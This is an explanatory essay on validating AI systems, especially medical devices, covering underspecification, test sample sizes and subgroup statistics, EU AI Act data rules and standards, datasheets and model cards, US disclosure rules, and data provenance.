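Even a maker that tests carefully on held-out data may not know which of several models with equally good scores to trust. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The model the maker gets then depends on small accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training.

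They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.2. One possibility is β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another is β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the first weeks equally well. But the total number of infections depends on the product βD, which is 3 in one case and 1.4 in the other. If nobody changes their behaviour, the epidemic eventually infects about 94% of people in the first case and 51% in the second. More data from the first weeks would not help much to choose between them.

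D'Amour and colleagues trained several models to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting numbers. The models scored about equally on held-out photographs from familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data.

Under a change control plan that requires only an equal score on the old held-out test, a company could retrain its device by the approved method, pass the test, and release a model that does worse at hospitals with a different camera.

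Later work showed that held-out scores are often more useful than this suggests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too. The relation was weaker in some cases, including a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. Holzinger and Colletti's result for ageing models, where the best initial scores came with the fastest decline, is another exception. A developer can't tell from the held-out score alone whether a new device will follow the usual pattern.

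A stress test measures the effect of deliberately changing one condition. Kopanitsa cites work by Zech and colleagues on a pneumonia detector that had learned hospital-specific clues and whose accuracy varied greatly between hospitals despite strong internal validation. Its developers could have tested it on X-rays from a hospital left out of training, or covered the parts of each X-ray outside the lungs. If two models have equal held-out scores and only one loses accuracy when those parts are covered, the other is the safer choice.

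The National Academies explain that developers have to rely on testing because methods for mathematically proving properties of neural networks still handle only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. They give the example of a program that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Testing it on pictures of bears on grass would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to check whether the program relied on snow.

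### A sequence for validation

A maker or hospital can reduce these risks by testing in this order:

1. State the intended use and the largest tolerable error rate.
2. Collect a sample from the setting where the device will work.
3. Test the device separately for each site and important subgroup.
4. Run it silently beside current practice.
5. Put it into use and keep monitoring it.

The tolerable error rate has to come first because it determines the size of the test. Suppose a device may fail dangerously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, and a test of n independent uses finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

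(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. With one failure in n uses, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the maker would need about 47,000 uses in total.

A device that only just meets the requirement will probably fail this test. Even a device with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing 30,000 uses without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, a device would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

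Test cases must also be independent and relevant to the failure being measured. Ten X-rays of each of 3,000 patients are not 30,000 independent trials. If the failure is a missed disease, only patients with the disease count as relevant cases. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a maker needs about 300 such cases without a miss. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 300 cases means testing about 15,000 patients. Makers therefore often add cases from archives, but these may be easier to diagnose than those seen in a clinic.

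The test sample should therefore consist, where possible, of consecutive patients from the setting where the device will be used, including those with blurred images or missing results. These patients may differ from those in the training data. The National Academies mention imaging systems that were trained at a university hospital and then used where many patients are military veterans or live in rural areas. As with the X-ray labels, the reference answers should not simply be the diagnoses of the hospital's own doctors.

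Results for each site are necessary because an average can combine a good hospital with a bad one, as the sepsis model's uneven results showed. Subgroups can differ in the same way, but small ones give very uncertain results. Suppose a device detects 9 of 10 cases in one subgroup. A common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible sensitivities:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

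Here p̂ is the observed share, 0.9, n is the number of cases, 10, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.79 ± 0.19, or roughly 60% to 98%, so the device may detect nearly all cases in this group or miss two in five. With 90 of 100 cases detected, the interval would be 83% to 94%. If the subgroup makes up 5% of patients and 2% of the subgroup has the disease, the maker would have to test 100,000 patients to find 100 such cases by chance, so it needs to seek out these cases.

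Testing many small subgroups also produces false alarms. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of exactly 90% in each of 20 subgroups, with 10 cases in each. There is a 77% chance that it detects seven or fewer of the 10 cases in at least one subgroup. A poor result in a small subgroup is a reason to collect more cases, but not proof that the device works badly there.

In a silent run, staff don't see the device's output, so it can't influence treatment. The run also tests what a stored dataset can't, such as whether laboratory results reach the device in time. The FDA's discussion paper calls this shadow deployment and lists it among the kinds of evidence that fall between a test on old records and a prospective study. A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the device. If the intended use depends on their response, the hospital needs a trial in which they see the output. Monitoring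 has to continue after that trial because a good result may not last.

### Whether every hospital can afford to test

The main objection to this sequence is the amount of work it takes. If one local test takes six weeks of a specialist's time, a hospital with 40 AI devices would need 240 weeks, or nearly five years of one person's work. It would also have to repeat much of that work as makers released updates. A small rural hospital may have no such specialist and too few patients to get a clear result.

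*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing the work of testing. A laboratory with data from many hospitals could test a device once for all of them and include enough patients from small subgroups. But it could not test a particular hospital's data feeds, where inputs can go missing, and missing inputs had the strongest association with lost calibration in Kopanitsa's study.

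Youssef and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They argue that good results at other hospitals do not establish that a model is reliable at the next one. They recommend testing the model at each site before it goes live and checking it regularly afterwards, an approach borrowed from how software companies monitor their products.

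The two proposals can be combined, because a local test can be much smaller after a large shared study. For example, if the shared study found a sensitivity of 90%, a hospital could check 30 of its own cases and investigate if the device missed seven or more.

| True sensitivity at the hospital | Chance that the check leads to an investigation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 60% | 98% |

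Thirty cases are enough to catch a severe failure, such as a broken data feed or an incompatible scanner, with few false alarms. Detecting a moderate decline reliably takes more cases, which similar hospitals could get by pooling their results. A small hospital might need several years to collect even 30 cases of a rare disease, so it would have to rely more on the pooled results and on checks of the device's inputs.

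Makers could also do more of the testing. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data, and Ren and colleagues favour a controlled introduction with closer monitoring for devices without robust evidence. Either approach would let patients benefit from a promising device while its maker collected the missing evidence. But if makers collected data only at large academic centres, which have the staff and records to make it easy, the small hospitals least able to run their own tests would still not know how well the device works for their patients.

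## Documenting where data came from and whom they represent

A small hospital that can't run its own tests has to judge a device partly from the maker's description of the training and test data. If that description lists the years, hospitals and scanners the data came from, the hospital can compare them with its own situation. From December 2027, European law will require developers of many AI systems to keep such records. The US government has proposed dropping a similar rule for hospital software.

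### What Article 10 requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover a target database like the one behind the Minab strike.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's data rules as they have stood since July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The system's intended purpose is the yardstick for all of these. ("Validation data" in the Act includes data for tuning a model during development, so the term does not match validation as the earlier sections use it.)

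The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A lender in Portugal, for instance, could not assume that a credit model trained on German applicants meets this requirement. A program that detects drowsy drivers might not meet it if all the drivers in its training videos knew someone was watching them.

The qualifiers matter because no large dataset is free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary, on the same page, omits "to the best extent possible" and describes the data as "free of errors". A developer who read only the summary might think that one wrong label breaks the law. The summary is not binding, but the binding text also leaves much open because it sets no numerical threshold for how representative the data must be.

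Article 10 also lists data management practices, several of which relate to the errors in earlier sections. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the first Epic model, that would have meant writing down that a billing code stands for sepsis. They must examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when an alert leads to treatment that changes the patient's record. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

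Time is not among the four kinds of setting listed in Article 10, and "updating" appears only in a list of ways to prepare data. A developer could reasonably treat the period the data comes from as part of the context, but the article does not explicitly require a collection date. Article 10 also covers only the data used to develop and test a system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system and control its inputs must make sure that those inputs are relevant and sufficiently representative. This arguably rules out outdated inputs, but the requirement does not mention them.

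### Sensitive data and privacy

To check whether a dataset includes enough people from each ethnic group, a developer needs to know their ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such information. Article 10(5) of the original EU AI Act allowed its use for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the American law firm Orrick, the amendment extends the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection.

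The Act's recitals set out the purpose of its rules. Under Recital 67, in an online copy of the Act from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. But these techniques can remove details needed for later checks. For example, the random date shifts in the Boston electrocardiogram database make it harder to tell whether a model gets worse over time.

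Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, providers should be presumed to meet the relevant data requirement if they trained and tested their system on data that reflect its intended setting. Providers still have to show that the data reflect the setting, so the presumption saves them little work in practice.

### Records, instructions and accuracy

Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data and how they were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. The provider must also describe the test data and keep dated, signed test reports. The documentation has to cover the system's limitations, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on.

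This file is mainly for regulators. Article 13 requires that the people who use the system get instructions stating the accuracy they can expect and the known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions have to include information about the training and test data only "when appropriate". A hospital that wants to know which cameras or scanners the developer used may therefore have to ask, even though the answer is in the developer's files.

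Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Robustness includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment. The Act sets no figure for either, as with representativeness. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating 91%, but a hospital would still need to know which patients and equipment that figure came from.

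### New dates and an unfinished standard

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

The numbers missing from the Act are supposed to come partly from harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The authorities then have to prove that the company's system breaks the rules. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including dataset quality.

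CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards bodies, are writing the standards. Euronews (2025) reported that the work was due in August 2025 but would run into 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN, work on the draft for datasets, prEN 18284, began in September 2024, and the draft will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

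The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the state of the draft in February. Experts had gone through it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January and were still making changes. They aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national bodies vote and comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the draft and a companion standard on bias as under development.

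In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If the enquiry on a delayed draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that supporters see the decision as a fair balance between speed and openness, while critics object that a smaller drafting group weakens the principle of consensus.

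The critics have a point about datasets. If reviewers found that a metric for representativeness ignored equipment, the first edition could still contain the flaw, and companies might follow it for years. One safeguard is that the Commission reviews a standard before it gets legal effect. Another is the enquiry, which drafts can fail. A draft on quality management failed in January 2026 after 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, although CEN and CENELEC had published the finished standard by July.

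Outsiders can't easily follow the development of EU standards for AI because drafts in progress are confidential. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies can already use the international ISO/IEC 5259 standards on data quality, but following them does not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

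### Representative of what?

The committee behind the draft faced this problem in spring 2025, when it surveyed its members and observers about who takes part in its work. Of the 195 eligible people, 146 replied, and ETUC cautions that the results may not be fully representative. Suppose 44 of those who replied, or 30%, worked for large companies. The true share among all 195 would be 23% (44/195) if none of the 49 others did, and 48% (93/195) if all of them did. Without information about the people who didn't reply, a 75% response rate leaves a range of 25 percentage points.

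Unlike a survey, a training set has no agreed population, so someone must first choose whom it should represent. That could be all Europeans, all patients with diabetes, or the patients who will visit a particular clinic next year. Article 10 points towards the last of these, because it ties the data to the intended purpose and setting.

The usual way to compare a dataset with the population is one characteristic at a time, for example by comparing the share of women in each. This can miss badly distorted combinations. A dataset made up entirely of young women and old men can match the population's shares by age and by sex while containing no old women.

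Article 10 lets developers meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, which makes the problem more likely. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 images of sick patients, all from camera A, and another supplies 1,000 images of healthy people, all from camera B. If the clinics that will use the system have equal numbers of both cameras, the combined dataset has the same mix of cameras as the clinics. A model could still get a perfect score on that dataset by recognising the camera instead of the disease.

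However, matching every combination is impossible. Four age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups, five sites and three camera types make 600 combinations. A dataset of 12,000 images would have an average of 20 images for each. If 2% of the patients had the disease, each combination would have less than one case on average.

The developer has to pick the characteristics that affect the system's errors. Eye colour may not matter to a program that reads chest X-rays, while the scanner may matter a great deal. The developer can find out by measuring performance separately for each value of a characteristic, but only if that characteristic was recorded. Without a record of which scanner took each X-ray, for example, nobody can check whether the dataset is representative of the scanners in use.

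"Sufficiently" can also refer to the number of cases from a group instead of the group's share of the dataset. A dataset that mirrors the population has few cases from small groups, so a developer may do better to collect more of them and correct for this when calculating the overall result. This makes the dataset more useful but less like the population, so it would be rated worse under a rule based only on shares.

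### A dataset with the right people and the wrong cameras

Suppose a company has built a program that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It tests the program on 400 patients with the disease, whose age and sex match those of patients in the clinics that plan to buy the program. Most of the test photographs came from large tabletop cameras, but the clinics mostly use handheld ones.

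| | Test set | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 52% |
| Over 60 | 45% | 45% |
| Handheld camera | 5% | 70% |

The program detects 350 of the 380 cases photographed with tabletop cameras (92%) and 15 of the 20 photographed with handheld ones (75%). Its overall sensitivity is 365/400, or 91%. If handheld photographs are spread evenly across sex and age groups, sensitivity will be close to 91% in every group, and a report with only those figures will look reassuring.

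To estimate the sensitivity in the clinics, an analyst weights the result for each camera by its share of cases there:

0.30 × 92% + 0.70 × 75% ≈ 80%

The program would miss about 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, rather than the roughly 90 expected from the test. This assumes it does as well on each type of camera in the clinics as it did in the test.

Even the figure of 80% is uncertain, because the result for handheld cameras is based on only 20 cases. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 20 runs from 53% to 89%. The program would detect about 65% of cases in the clinics if the true figure for handheld cameras were at the bottom of that range, and about 90%, nearly as good as the test result, if it were at the top. Nobody yet knows, then, whether the program is good enough for these clinics. Measuring the handheld sensitivity to within about five points would take roughly 290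 cases.

The population stability index, which hospitals use to detect drift, can also compare a test set with a clinic. It is zero here for age and sex. For the camera it is

(0.70 − 0.05) ln(0.70 / 0.05) + (0.30 − 0.95) ln(0.30 / 0.95) ≈ 2.5

which is far above the 0.20 that Luchian and colleagues treated as substantial. But the index would be just as high if the program worked equally well with both cameras, so a hospital still needs the results by camera.

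### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a standard document. The idea came from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating conditions and test results. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Annex IV of the AI Act uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data.

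*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a companion document for finished models. A model card states the model's intended use, the uses to avoid, and test results. It breaks those results down by "factors", which include groups of people, instruments (such as the type of camera) and surroundings (such as the lighting). A completed card for the eye program would have listed results for handheld cameras separately.

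The answers are useful only if they are specific. These questions are the most likely to expose the kinds of error described in the earlier sections.

| Question | What a specific answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| When did each record originate, and when did someone last verify it? | An entry that nobody has checked for years, as in the Minab target database |
| Which sites and equipment did the data come from? | A camera or scanner that the buyer uses and the developer never tested |
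| Which cases did the developers leave out? | Patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, whom Duke's researchers excluded |
| What made a case count as positive, and who decided? | A billing code standing in for a disease |
| What does a blank or default value mean? | Drugs that the laboratory in Iași never tested, coded as "susceptible" |
| Which conditions have few examples or none? | A rare event on which the average score has no bearing |
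| When will someone review this document? | A description of a dataset or model that has since changed |

A datasheet that gives only the date of the newest data can mislead, even if that date is correct. In the training data for the language model RedPajama, for example, older versions of Wikipedia far outnumbered the newest copy. For data from the web, a useful datasheet gives both the date when software collected a page and the date of the text on it.

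Developers fill in these documents themselves and can report only the gaps they know about. The model card for the roadside detector that learned a video-game texture would probably have looked excellent, because the developers didn't know about the texture. Still, a statement that all the pictures came from one game engine might have made a car maker suspicious. Documentation of this kind can probably do no more than let a reader with different knowledge notice something the author missed.

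### What developers publish in practice

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Just over half omitted the size of the training sample, and about 95% gave no demographic information. A hospital relying on these summaries could seldom compare even age and sex, let alone cameras.

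The audit covers only public information. The FDA may have received more, and some makers supply details to customers who ask. The datasets may have been representative, but the figures show that outsiders usually have no way to find out.

Developers of general-purpose models disclose little about their data too. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers changed both their criteria and the set of companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a bad dataset.

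Developers have real reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed list of sources helps competitors and can help a copyright owner sue. But these are weak reasons to withhold collection dates, types of equipment or label definitions, which are the details a buyer most needs.

### The American rule on source attributes

The most specific disclosure rule in the United States covers health records software. The health department runs a certification programme for such software, and most American hospitals use certified products. In December 2023 the department finalised a rule that requires developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software to give users access to a list of "source attributes". The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

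There are 31 attributes for predictive tools, including the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, the criteria for including and excluding training data, the results of any external validation, and the schedule for updates. Two of them correspond closely to the eye program example. The developer has to describe how well the training data represent patients demographically and, separately, how relevant the data are to the setting where the tool will be used. Even if the data represented patients well demographically, the developer could still have to disclose a problem with the cameras under the second attribute.

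The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum performance. If a tool has never been externally validated, the developer can say so and keep supplying the tool.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a broader deregulation of health software. The proposal alone did not release developers from the requirement, because it has no legal force until the department issues a final rule.

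The case for removal is that the documents cost money to write and maintain, few doctors and nurses open them, and completing a form doesn't make a tool better. Epic's first sepsis model gives this some support. By Epic's account, customers could already see the formula, but the model's weakness became widely known only after researchers in Michigan tested it. Large hospitals can also demand information in their contracts.

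On the other side, the document matters most to the analyst who reads it before a hospital switches a tool on. One such reader is enough, and clicks by nurses and other clinical staff don't measure whether the analyst read it. Small hospitals have little bargaining power, so they would lose the most if hospitals had to negotiate for the information in their contracts. Developers may also save little, since competent ones have to know their exclusion criteria and test results anyway. The case seems stronger for a shorter list that drops general descriptions of process and keeps the dates, sites, exclusions, label and validation results.

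### Provenance, tampering and drift

A datasheet doesn't help if the data have changed since it was written. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI addressed this problem in *AI Data Security*, joint guidance issued in May 2025 with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers unreliable data suppliers, deliberate tampering and data drift.

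Its advice on provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled them, relies partly on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The supplier calculates the hash of a dataset and signs it digitally.
2. The developer recalculates the hash on receiving the data. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the file on the way.
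3. Each time someone cleans, merges or relabels the data, a log records who did it, when, and the new hash.
4. Before training, the developer checks the data against the latest entry in the log.

A provenance log that stores a hash of each record lets a developer detect tampering and accidental damage, and trace a bad batch to its source. A developer can't use the hash to detect an outdated record, because the hash still matches if nobody has changed the record. The log therefore also needs the date when someone last checked the record against current facts.

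The guidance recommends monitoring a system's inputs and outputs for drift and retraining it on new data when necessary. It suggests that slow changes usually point to drift and abrupt ones to possible tampering. That is a sensible first guess for a security team, but a new camera, a changed laboratory routine or a software update can also cause abrupt changes in the data. A log of equipment and software changes would help staff distinguish these causes from tampering.

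### A limitation statement that a clinic can act on

Many product documents contain a warning that performance may vary in populations that differ from the training data. The warning is always true, so it gives a clinic no reason to do anything differently. A useful statement gives the clinic figures to compare with its own, tells staff what to do when they don't match, and has a date after which it no longer holds. For the imaginary eye program, it might read:

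> This program sorts retinal photographs of adults with diabetes so that a specialist can read the most urgent first. We tested it on photographs taken at four eye clinics in two cities between March 2022 and June 2024, excluding the 6% that were too blurred to grade. We counted a patient as having the disease if at least two of three specialists, who did not see the program's output, said the photograph required a referral. The program detected 350 of 380 cases photographed with tabletop cameras (92%; 95% interval 89% to 94%) and 15 of 20 photographed with handheld cameras (75%; 53% to 89%). We have not tested it on children. Clinics should not use the program to postpone reading handheld photographs until a test on at least 290 handheld cases puts the lower end of the interval above 85%. They should send every blurred photograph to a specialist. A clinic that replaces a camera or changes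 its software should run the program without using its output until the clinic has repeated the test. We will retest the program by 30 June 2027, and these figures expire after that date unless we have replaced them.
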